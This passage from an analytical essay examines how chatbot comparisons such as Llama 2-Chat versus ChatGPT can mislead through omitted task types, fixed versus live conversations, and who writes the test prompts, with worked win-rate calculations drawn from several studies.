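In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models came close to ChatGPT in quality. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues examined such claims by training their own imitators, open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT output that was already public. This material consisted of about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers.

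Raters compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The comparison was blind and allowed ties, and a majority vote among three raters decided each pair. The 71 raters judged about 70% of the imitation model's outputs to be equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

That 70% counts ties as successes. If each tie counted as half a success, the score would be between 35% and 70%, depending on how many ties there were. Still, the raters preferred ChatGPT only about 30% of the time, and the researchers write that the quality of the answers surprised them at first.

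They then ran three benchmarks with fixed right answers. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, Natural Questions has factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, and HumanEval has Python problems that are marked by running the code. On all three, training on the broad collection of ChatGPT answers improved the original open model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15% and the 7-billion-parameter model from 17% to 10%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Starting with a larger model improved scores, but training on more ChatGPT answers did not.

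Narrow training worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers modeled on Natural Questions, and the larger model reached 27% after training on them. So the imitators could learn a particular skill, but the broad collection had mostly taught them ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitator. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. One published imitator answer, about two methods of reinforcement learning, follows the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but is completely wrong.

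### Missing tasks and missed errors

The human ratings could look better than the benchmark results for two reasons. The raters saw no code, so they could not notice that the imitation models were bad at it. They presumably did see factual questions, since general questions made up 16% of a sample of 50 ShareGPT queries that the researchers sorted by hand. On those questions, the problem was more likely that raters misjudged the answers. Gudibande and colleagues argue that raters without expertise or much time miss errors in a confident, well-organised answer.

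A rough calculation shows that the omission of code can't fully explain the 70%. Coding also made up 16% of the 50 queries. If the target use had that share of coding, and the imitator had lost every coding comparison, its 70% would have fallen to 0.84 × 70, or about 59%. Raters would still have found most of its answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. Fifty queries are a small sample, but coding would have to make up nearly 29% of the target use for losses on every coding comparison to bring the figure down to 50%.

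Missed errors may not explain all of the rest. Many ordinary requests don't require facts that a small model lacks. Two models can write equally good birthday toasts even if one knows far less about history, and a rater who calls the toasts equal is right. Training on ChatGPT's answers also made the open models much better at following instructions, a real improvement that none of the three benchmarks was designed to measure.

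To measure the two faults separately, an evaluator could first have experts check the same 255 pairs of answers for errors. Any change in the win rate would be due to the judges. The evaluator could then add coding prompts and score the answers with tests, and any further change would be due to the missing tasks. Gudibande and colleagues did neither, but they recommend using domain experts and harder prompts. This would improve the evaluation, but it would change the judges and the prompts at the same time.

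The result doesn't transfer directly to Llama 2-Chat. Meta started from a much larger model and trained it on its own annotators' preferences, so there is no reason to think it had learned only ChatGPT's style. But the experiment shows that an open model can do well in a blind human comparison on prompts without code even when it is much less capable than the commercial model. Whether that happened in Meta's comparison depends on how the two models did on the tasks that Meta left out.

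### Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on the missing tasks

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mainly presents Tülu 2, a family of open models. For comparison, it also tests Llama 2-Chat 70B and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the version of ChatGPT that Meta used, in one common setup.

| Test | Llama 2-Chat 70B | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems solved within ten tries | 52.1% | 88.4% |
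| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 59.0% | 76.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 49.0% | 66.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.9% | 67.9% |
| AlpacaEval (win rate against a reference model) | 94.5% | 83.6% |

ChatGPT led Llama 2-Chat by 36 points on code and by 17 each on mathematics and reasoning. Llama 2-Chat led in the last row, AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared each model's answers to general instructions with those of a fixed reference model. Which model seems clearly better therefore depends on whether a reader sees only AlpacaEval or only the first three rows. Ivison and colleagues caution that OpenAI may have trained its models on some of the benchmark questions, which would exaggerate ChatGPT's lead.

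*GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a second common test, used the base version of Llama 2 70B, before its training as a chatbot. The same ChatGPT version led it by 53.9% to 12.7% on HumanEval, with one try per problem, and by 33.4% to 3.7% on competition mathematics. Llama 2 was slightly ahead on BIG-Bench Hard, at 65.0% to 63.8%. The evidence for a gap is therefore stronger for code and mathematics than for reasoning in general.

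Touvron and colleagues described the base Llama 2 70B as close to GPT-3.5 in mathematics, with scores of 56.8% and 57.1% on GSM8K. But they took the GPT-3.5 score from OpenAI instead of running the test themselves, and GSM8K scores vary greatly with the setup. Zheng and colleagues got 39.1% from gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 when the examples in the prompt gave only answers and 78.2% when the examples showed the working. With the working shown to both models, ChatGPT led by 22 points. The near tie in Meta's table probably arose because the two models were tested differently. On code, Touvron and colleagues acknowledged a significant gap, with GPT-3.5 scoring 48.1% on HumanEval and Llama 2 70B scoring 29.9%.

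These accuracies can be turned into a rough win rate. Imagine a judge who cares only whether an answer is correct, and declares a tie when both are right or both are wrong. Let a be the first model's accuracy and b the second's. The first model wins when it alone is right and loses when the other alone is right. The cases in which both are right count equally towards a and b, so they cancel, and wins minus losses equals a − b. Therefore

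score with ties halved = 50% + (a − b) / 2.

For GSM8K in the test by Ivison and colleagues, this gives Llama 2-Chat 50 + (59 − 76)/2, or 41.5%, and BIG-Bench Hard gives the same result. For HumanEval with one try, Meta's figures give 40.9% and Zheng and colleagues' figures give 29.4%, both for the base model. Real users also care about clear explanations, and their requests aren't much like benchmark problems. Still, a plausible score on the missing tasks is about 29% to 42%, well below the 51.75% that readers assume if they ignore the omission.

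### Bounds on the true score

Without any benchmark, a reader can still say how far the missing tasks could move the result. The score on the excluded part, w_x, can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1. Putting those two values into the formula for the true score gives

(1 − s) × W ≤ true score ≤ (1 − s) × W + s.

For W = 51.75% and s = 20%, the lower bound is 0.8 × 51.75, or 41.4%, and the upper bound is 20 points higher, at 61.4%. The bounds are always s apart, regardless of the measured score or the number of prompts. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator weighted the included tasks correctly and that the judges were right about them, so any error in either adds to the uncertainty.

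Llama 2-Chat's lead was so small that omitting even a small share of tasks puts it in doubt. The lower bound on its overall score drops below 50% once the excluded share exceeds 1.75/51.75, or about 3.4%. At s = 20%, Llama 2-Chat would have needed a score of at least 43% on the excluded tasks to stay ahead. All the benchmark-based estimates are below 43%. They put its overall score between 47.3% and 49.7%, so including code and reasoning would have turned its slight lead into a slight deficit. Many people would still call the two models "on par" at 49%, though fewer would at 47%.

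### How much chatbot use is coding

The right value of s depends on who is asking and where. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation for 3% and data analysis for 0.4%. Among work-related messages, the three together made up just over 10% by July 2025. The data exclude business accounts and developers who use the models through OpenAI's API.

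Claude's users ask for far more technical help. In its Economic Index report of March 2026, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations on Claude.ai to the occupations that usually do such work, and assigned 35% to computer and mathematical occupations. For the June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, and found that code and technical work made up about a sixth of those in chat and in Cowork, a related product. Much of the difference between the two figures probably comes from the definitions. For example, asking why a program crashes is computer work, but Claude produces an explanation in response.

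The table applies these shares, and the 30% share that Jung and colleagues found for programming and software on LMArena, to Meta's measured score of 51.75%. The last column replaces the extreme assumptions with the benchmark-based range of 29.4% to 41.5% for the missing tasks.

| Target use | Excluded share | Bounds | Benchmark-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT, programming only | 4.2% | 49.6–53.8% | 50.8–51.3% |
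| Consumer ChatGPT, with calculation and data analysis | 7.6% | 47.8–55.4% | 50.1–51.0% |
| Consumer ChatGPT, work-related messages | about 10% | 46.6–56.6% | 49.5–50.7% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, by type of output | about 17% | 43.1–59.8% | 48.0–50.0% |
| LMArena votes | about 30% | 36.2–66.2% | 45.0–48.7% |
| Claude.ai, by occupation | 35% | 33.6–68.6% | 43.9–48.2% |

Leaving out code did little harm for people who use a chatbot as most ChatGPT customers do, because Llama 2-Chat would probably have kept its small lead with code prompts included. Including them would probably have erased that lead for users like Claude's or LMArena's, and the bounds are so wide that the measured score alone is weak evidence. These shares date from 2024 to 2026, so they don't describe what people asked in July 2023, when programmers may have been a larger proportion of users.

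Reasoning is harder to count than coding because people rarely ask for it by name. Tutoring and teaching made up another 10.2% of the ChatGPT messages. Some of those must be about mathematics homework and others about French verbs, but the published categories don't separate them. If all of them counted as reasoning, the excluded share for consumer ChatGPT would rise from 7.6% to 17.8%, and the bounds would widen to 42.5% and 60.3%. How reasoning is defined matters more here than the exact figure for code.

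The shares also change over time. ChatGPT's technical category, which covers programming, calculation and data analysis, fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding agents and tools built on the API, and Anthropic reports a similar shift away from Claude.ai. With a 12% share, Meta's true score could be anywhere from 45.5% to 57.5%, while a 5% share narrows the range to 49.2% to 54.2%. As programmers leave the chat window, a comparison without code better describes the remaining users but hardly describes the programmers. For a coding agent that spends 90% of its time on code, the same 51.75% would be consistent with a true score anywhere between 5% and 95%.

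## Single-turn and multi-turn prompts

In Meta's comparison with ChatGPT, 46% of the prompts were single messages and 54% were conversations. This split can affect a win rate, just as the mix of topics can. Evaluators can test conversation in two quite different ways, and Meta used only one.

### Three tests of a chatbot

In the simplest of three kinds of test, the model answers one message. In the second, the evaluator supplies a conversation that ends with a user's message, and the model writes the next reply. In the third, the model writes every reply, a real or simulated user responds, and the judge rates the conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on conversation, calls the second kind static and the third interactive, because a model's reply affects what happens next only in the third.

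A user might ask for a dinner menu and mention three messages later that a guest can't eat nuts. In a fixed conversation, both models reply to that last message, with the same unsuitable menu earlier in the conversation. A model that writes its own replies throughout a live conversation might ask about allergies at the start and avoid the problem.

Fixed conversations are cheaper and make the comparison more controlled. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, uses them so that every model faces an identical context. The paper rejects the alternative of playing pre-recorded user messages one by one, because a follow-up can stop making sense once a model's reply departs from the script.

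Meta used the first test for its single-turn prompts and the second for its multi-turn prompts. Neither Llama 2-Chat nor ChatGPT had to hold a whole conversation.

### Continuing another model's conversation

Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to produce the conversations in four ways:

- chatting with ChatGPT
- chatting with Llama 2-Chat
- getting a reply from each model at every turn and keeping the better one
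- switching between the two models from turn to turn

Touvron and colleagues used four methods to generate the conversations so that the comparison would be fair. If all the conversations had come from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat would always have had to continue from its competitor's replies, with their tone, formatting and mistakes. With four methods, each model sometimes continues from its own replies, sometimes from the other's and sometimes from a mixture. The paper doesn't report how many conversations came from each method or how the win rate differed between them.

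Research on newer models shows that a model's performance can change when it takes over a conversation from another model. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write every reply but the last and another write the last. They tried all pairings of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, and compared each result with the second model's result when it wrote every reply itself. On Multi-IF, where each of three turns adds instructions that a program can check, switching changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. Of the 72 pairings of different models, 18 showed a statistically significant change, compared with about four expected by chance.

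Some models did better when they took over a conversation from another model. GPT-5-nano gained 13 points when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because the earlier replies gave it an example of a format that met the instructions. But Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost 8 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano.

Effects of that size could account for some of Llama 2-Chat's lead, but probably not all of it. Suppose that ChatGPT's success rate fell by eight points when it continued a Llama 2-Chat conversation, that Llama 2-Chat had no such loss, and that each method supplied a quarter of the conversations. If judges cared only about success and ties counted as half a win, an eight-point loss would shift the score by four points. Across all prompts, this would have raised Llama 2-Chat's score by 4 × 0.25 × 0.54, or about half a point. If ChatGPT had also suffered the full loss in both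 kinds of mixed conversation, the gain would have been 1.6 points, nearly all of the 1.75 by which Llama 2-Chat's score exceeded 50%. That would require a large and completely one-sided effect, which the use of four methods makes less likely.

Meta's other opponents seem to have been at a greater disadvantage than ChatGPT. Touvron and colleagues name only ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat as the models annotators conversed with, so Falcon, Vicuna and the rest apparently always continued other models' conversations, while Llama 2-Chat often continued its own.

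### What the last reply leaves out

Meta's annotators rated only the final reply, so their ratings didn't reflect whether a model had noticed and corrected an early misunderstanding or repeated a mistake for five turns. Keeping the better reply at each turn also removes many of the errors a model would have to recover from. A good final reply doesn't show whether the user got what they wanted or how many messages it took.

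*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) shows how a fixed history can hide a failure. A model played the controller for 36 turns, once with its own earlier transmissions as the history and once with the correct ones. Under one overloaded set of instructions, the model's transmissions drifted away from the correct ones within ten turns when it worked from its own history, and never recovered. At one point it answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff to another facility. With the correct history, it handled the same handoff properly and its performance stayed level throughout. Under three lighter sets of instructions, the two histories gave indistinguishable results, so a fixed history doesn't always make a model look better.

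### Turn counts and the missing system prompt

Touvron and colleagues plotted Llama 2-Chat's win rate against ChatGPT by the number of turns in the prompt and by the combined length of prompt and answers, and saw no trend in either. They could have missed a difference of a few points, because sorting the conversations by length leaves fewer in each group. In a group of 300, for example, a 36% win rate is typically off by almost three points by chance. The number of turns measures how much conversation a model had read, so the result can't show whether either model gets worse as its own mistakes accumulate.

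A second human evaluation did find different win rates for single-turn and multi-turn prompts. When Meta reran the comparison without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44% overall and from 36% to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts.

Touvron and colleagues don't give the new win rate on conversations, but it follows from the other two if the rerun used the same numbers of prompts. Single-turn prompts then made up 45.9% of the total and multi-turn prompts 54.1%, so

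0.459 × 49 + 0.541 × m = 44,

which gives a multi-turn win rate m of about 40%. The same calculation for the main comparison gives 36%.

| ChatGPT's system prompt | All prompts | Single-turn | Multi-turn (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Llama 2-Chat's | 36% | 36% | about 36% |
| None | 44% | nearly 49% | about 40% |

The estimate isn't very sensitive to the assumption. If the rerun had used equal numbers of each kind, the multi-turn win rate would have been 39%.

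The mix of single messages and conversations made no difference to the win rate in the main comparison, but it could have moved the win rate by about nine points in the rerun. An evaluator who checked only the main comparison might have concluded that the number of turns didn't matter for this pair of models.

Removing ChatGPT's system prompt raised Llama 2-Chat's win rate by about 13 points on single messages and about four on conversations. Touvron and colleagues offer no explanation. Perhaps ChatGPT's answers in a conversation followed the pattern of its earlier replies, so the system prompt made more difference on single messages. That would fit Khraishi and colleagues' finding that models often continue a format they inherit.

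The rerun also shows how much an apparently minor choice can matter. Touvron and colleagues don't report its tie rate, so the exact change in Llama 2-Chat's score can't be calculated. With each tie counted as half a win, the score would have risen from 51.75% to 55.75% if all the extra wins had previously been ties, or to 59.75% if they had all been losses. Meta based its headline result on the setup less favorable to its own model.

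### MT-Bench

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions from 2023, was an early attempt to test conversation directly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Each model continues from its own first answer, as it would in a live conversation, but the user's second message is fixed in advance.

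Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged pairs of answers. They preferred two commercial models, Claude and GPT-3.5, more often on the second turn than on the first. The researchers concluded that a second turn better distinguishes models with advanced abilities. The quality of the first answer may also have affected the results on both turns, since a model that wrote a poor blog post then had to rewrite it. Less consistent judging is unlikely to explain the difference, because when neither of two people declared a tie, they agreed 81% of the time on first turns and 82% on second turns.

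The results varied far more by category. In mathematics, GPT-3.5's average win rate against the other models was 63.8%, while the open model Vicuna-13B's was 18.0%. In the humanities, the rates were 53.8% and 47.5%. GPT-3.5 led Vicuna by an average of 17.6 points across all eight categories, and by 12.9 points without reasoning, mathematics and coding, the kinds of task that Meta left out. These figures are rough because each category had only ten questions. The models are also long obsolete.

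### The same task in one message or several

MT-Bench doesn't show how much worse a model performs when a task is spread over a conversation, because its second questions differ from its first ones. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) kept the task the same by splitting each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. For example, a word problem about making snowballs became an opening question followed by separate messages giving the rate of production, the target and the rate of melting. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

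Fifteen models took part in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, they scored 39% lower, in relative terms, when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it whole. When they received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then stick to it.

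If two models decline by about the same amount in multi-turn conversations, the win rate between them stays roughly the same. Based on figures from Laban and colleagues, the seven open-weight models kept an average of 60.9% of their single-message performance in such conversations, and the eight commercial models kept 61.1%. This suggests that testing only single messages favors neither group.

Results can differ for particular pairs of models. The table compares the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two of the six tasks. I chose this pair because it shows large reversals.

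| Task | Form | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing commands for other software | One message | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| | Conversation | 71.0% | 33.3% |
| Elementary mathematics | One message | 91.7% | 85.4% |
| | Conversation | 61.5% | 70.0% |

The two models were even at writing commands from a single message, but Llama was far ahead in conversation. In mathematics, Llama led on single messages and Claude led in conversation. Testing with only single-turn or only multi-turn prompts would have hidden these differences.

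Newer models still score lower in conversation than on single messages. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models and found losses ranging from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 points for the open-weight Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on single messages but not the smallest loss. Training can close much of the gap, at least in small models. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer in conversation as they would answer a complete request, which raised their performance in conversation to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance.

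Researchers disagree about what these losses mean for real users. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes much of the loss to simulated users who never correct a model's wrong assumptions, and reports a substantial recovery when another component rewrites the user's messages to clarify their intent. Laban and colleagues think their simulation understates the problem, because their simulated users always eventually supply all the necessary information. Both points are reasonable, so the 39% figure is stronger evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in ordinary use.

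The loss also depends on the kind of conversation. Laban and colleagues found no clear loss when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document a few sentences at a time, since each part could be translated on its own. They didn't test creative writing, one of Meta's five categories.

*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Meta's design. It placed up to seven earlier exchanges on related topics before a self-contained request. GPT-4.1 then compared each model's reply with a fixed answer that an older GPT-4 had given to the request alone. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length.

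| Model | Single message | End of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6% | 67.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 18.7% |

These changes are much smaller than those in the split-instruction tests, probably because the last message contained everything the model needed. They are still large enough to affect a close comparison. Olmo 3.1 32B's lead over Qwen 3 8B shrank from 10.4 points to 3.5, and GPT-5 Chat's lead over GPT-5.2 from 5 points to 1.4.

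### Fixed and live conversations compared

A fixed conversation replaces a model's own earlier replies with text the evaluator chose. A model's own replies can help or harm its later answers. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models each attempted 48 tasks twice, once with their earlier replies in view and once from a fresh prompt. They succeeded only with the fresh prompt in 34 cases and only with the earlier replies in five.

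Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. On tasks with a clear right or wrong result, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The average score rose by 2.7 points, but DeepSeek V3.2's fell by 14.9. Changing the conversation history may therefore raise one model's score and lower another's.

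The quality of the supplied replies can even reverse a ranking. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) tested role-playing with the same plot and user messages but with either well-written or degraded earlier replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the good replies and below it after the degraded ones. In *TurnWise*, Graf and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they replaced GPT-4's replies with those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Six versions of Olmo 3 7B stayed in the same order, and their win rates moved by less than two points. The difference may be because role-play depends heavily on what came before, whereas the requests in *TurnWise* could stand alone.

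Fixed scripts can give results close to those of live conversation at a much lower cost. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared the two over six turns of translated dialogue. The live version scored significantly higher in four of 12 comparisons, and the other eight showed no significant difference. Translation is a favorable case for scripts, though, because a translator has little influence over what the speakers say next, whereas a chatbot can change the rest of the conversation by asking a good question.

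Real users can change the comparison in ways that neither a script nor a simulated user would reveal. *ChatBench* (2025) compared people's accuracy on benchmark questions when they had a model's help with the model's accuracy alone. People working with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With the much smaller open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, they did worse than the model alone on 39% and better on 44%. Users added knowledge that the weaker model lacked and often failed to get the stronger model's best answer, so the choice of model affected their accuracy less than the models' solo scores would suggest.

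## Who writes the prompts

In Meta's comparison, the single messages came from Meta's staff and the conversations from annotators. Llama 2-Chat's win rates on the two were nearly equal in the main comparison but about nine points apart in the rerun without a system prompt for ChatGPT. The design does not separate the effect of the extra turns from the effect of who wrote the prompts.

Who writes the prompts can affect a win rate in two ways. People write about what interests them, so a single group of writers gives some kinds of request too much weight. The prompts may also resemble the data used to train one of the two models, which gives that model an advantage. Reweighting the kinds of request can correct the first problem but not the second, because training on similar data raises the model's win rate within each kind.

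### Five kinds of author

Paid annotators write the prompts their instructions ask for and don't need the answers, so they probably write too many requests that are easy to invent, such as for a short story or a restaurant recommendation, and too few that depend on a real contract or a broken spreadsheet. Developers also pay annotators to produce training data, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, so test conversations from annotators with similar instructions would resemble that model's training data more than they would resemble ChatGPT's.

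Developers who write their own test prompts draw on their own interests and on what they built the model to do. These prompts are most likely to overlap with the training examples when the same team writes both.

A language model can write prompts too, as GPT-4 did for the 80 Vicuna prompts that several open-model developers used in 2023. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna*, the group devised eight categories, including roleplay, coding and mathematics, and picked ten of GPT-4's questions for each. The mix therefore reflects a wish for variety, not how often people ask for each kind of help. Questions from a model are likely to be clearer and more complete than real messages, and they may suit open models trained on text from OpenAI's models. GPT-4 also rated the answers, so a blind spot in GPT-4 could have affected both the questions and the ratings.

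A developer's own prompts do not always favor its model. LMSYS had put its model, Vicuna, at 90% of ChatGPT's quality on the Vicuna prompts, but it soon wrote a harder set, MT-Bench. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reported noticeable gaps on MT-Bench between open models, including Vicuna, and proprietary ones.

People post what they think is worth sharing, so public posts favor requests with funny or impressive answers. Open-model developers often download these posts. The website ShareGPT, where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, supplied training data for Vicuna, Koala and the imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues built. A test set of shared conversations therefore resembles the training data of many open chatbots from 2023.

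Users of a live service ask for things they want, but each service attracts different users. Software questions are common on Chatbot Arena, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a sample of 33,000 conversations from the site with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out questions about long documents. Its mix of users changes over time as well. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Prompts from live services are likely to favor commercial developers, who can collect such prompts from their own customers.

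### Koala's two sets of 180 prompts

Koala and Alpaca were two of the first open chatbots that university groups built from Meta's LLaMA models. In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) compared them on two sets of 180 prompts. The first set, which Alpaca's developers had used, came from Self-Instruct, a project whose method also produced Alpaca's training data. The second consisted of real, mostly conversational queries that people had posted online. About 100 crowd workers compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and could declare a tie.

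Koala and Alpaca were about level on Alpaca's prompts. On the online queries, raters preferred Koala nearly half the time and judged it equal or better in 70% of cases. Counting each tie as half a win, Koala scored just under 60%, so the change of prompts raised its score by almost ten points.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the online queries were more similar to Koala's training data, and call the result "perhaps not surprising". They add that these queries are probably also closer to how people use chatbots. If so, Koala's advantage is real for those users, because it is sensible to train a model on the kinds of requests it will receive. The advantage would mislead a reader whose requests are more like Alpaca's prompts.

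Geng and colleagues guarded against copies by removing any test query with a BLEU score above 20% against a training example. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share, so the filter catches reworded copies but not new questions of the same kind as the training examples. In a similar collection, Gudibande and colleagues found that a query's closest match among the others had an average BLEU similarity of 8%, so a new query from the same source would usually pass a 20% filter.

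Koala, unlike Alpaca, had trained on both kinds of prompt, because its training data included the 52,000 examples used for Alpaca. This might explain why it tied with Alpaca on one set and won on the other. But Geng and colleagues also trained a version of Koala on ChatGPT's answers alone, without Alpaca's examples, and it did slightly better than the full version on both sets. The difference may be chance, but there is no sign that Alpaca's examples helped Koala, even on Alpaca's prompts. Koala may instead have done well because it was better at conversation.

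### Guanaco and ChatGPT on two prompt sets

A comparison with ChatGPT itself shows a similar shift. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) presented a way to train large models with less memory and used it to build Guanaco, a family of open chatbots with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They trained Guanaco on conversations from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced project in many languages. They tested it on the 80 Vicuna prompts and on 953 user messages from Open Assistant data kept out of training, each shown with any earlier turns of its conversation.

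For every pair of models, GPT-4 picked the better answer or declared a tie. Dettmers and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a tie worth half a win. Guanaco-65B had a rating of 1022 on the Vicuna prompts and ChatGPT had 966. The lead of 56 points gives Guanaco an expected score of 58%. On the Open Assistant prompts, Guanaco trailed by 1008 to 1015, which gives it 49%. The table converts the other ratings in the same way, with GPT-4 as the judge throughout.

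| Model | Lead over ChatGPT, Vicuna prompts | Expected score | Lead over ChatGPT, Open Assistant prompts | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 382 | 90% | 279 | 83% |
| Guanaco-65B | 56 | 58% | −7 | 49% |
| Guanaco-33B | 26 | 54% | −13 | 48% |
| Vicuna-13B | 8 | 51% | −79 | 39% |
| Guanaco-13B | −53 | 42% | −130 | 32% |
| Guanaco-7B | −87 | 38% | −155 | 29% |

Dettmers and colleagues conclude that the Vicuna prompts favor open models and the Open Assistant prompts favor ChatGPT. The second claim is safer. Every model in the table, including GPT-4, which is not open, did worse against ChatGPT on the Open Assistant prompts, so something about those prompts suited ChatGPT in particular.

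Human raters judged only the Vicuna prompts. Their ratings of 1023 for Guanaco-65B and 916 for ChatGPT convert to an expected win rate of 65% for Guanaco-65B. Comparing that figure with the 49% would not isolate the effect of the prompts, because the judge also differs.

The ratings are also less certain than they look. Dettmers and colleagues give a margin of ±1 point for the Vicuna ratings, but they calculated it by processing the same results in 10,000 random orders. The margin doesn't include chance variation in which 80 prompts were used, which alone could move a head-to-head score by five or six percentage points. Guanaco's 58% and the nine-point drop may therefore both be partly due to chance.

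If the drop is real, training on similar prompts can't explain it, because Guanaco did worse on prompts from the same source as its training data. Other differences between the two sets could matter more. People wrote the Open Assistant prompts, whereas GPT-4 wrote the Vicuna prompts. The Open Assistant prompts are also in several languages and include earlier conversation. ChatGPT may have been better than Guanaco in languages other than English, but Dettmers and colleagues did not separate the results by language.

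Guanaco may still have had an advantage on the Open Assistant prompts that these differences concealed, since its training data also came from Open Assistant. Comparing the two 13-billion-parameter models gives a rough check. Vicuna-13B led Guanaco-13B by 61 Elo points on the Vicuna prompts, which Vicuna's developers had selected, and by 51 on the Open Assistant prompts. Those leads give Vicuna-13B expected scores of 59% and 57%, a difference of less than two percentage points before rounding.

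The larger Guanaco models gained more on Vicuna-13B. Dettmers and colleagues wonder whether this was because Guanaco's training data was multilingual, while Vicuna's was only in English. But Guanaco-13B had the same multilingual training and barely gained, so size probably mattered too.

Training data made a bigger difference when the two tests had different formats. Dettmers and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter model on FLAN v2, a large collection of standard language tasks, and another on Chip2, which is closer to chat. The FLAN model did better on MMLU's exam questions, by 51.4% to 41.6%. But on the Vicuna prompts, which GPT-4 graded, the Chip2 model earned 59.5% of ChatGPT's score and the FLAN model 47.0%. Training on chat data improved results on chat prompts, but a model trained on one source of chat data did not visibly benefit when the test prompts came from that same source.

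### LIMA's 300 prompts

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote most of the test prompts for *LIMA* themselves. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, to show that a strong base model needs little further training to become a good assistant, and tested it on 300 prompts. One group of the researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts, based on their own interests or their friends', and the other 70 were questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. A second group of the researchers wrote 200 of the training prompts.

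Zhou and colleagues divided their team into two groups to keep the test independent of the training data. They report in a footnote that this only partly worked, because the groups had "significant contact" beforehand and some shared assumptions are visible in the prompts. They also examined 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 43 of the prompts had a training example in a related format, such as a request for advice or a letter.

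Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of four commercial systems from April 2023.

| Competitor | LIMA equal or better | Competitor better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |

The middle column counts ties as successes, so LIMA appears to beat Bard even though the raters preferred Bard's answers more often. If ties counted as half a success, LIMA's score against GPT-4 would be at most 43%, and lower if there were any ties.

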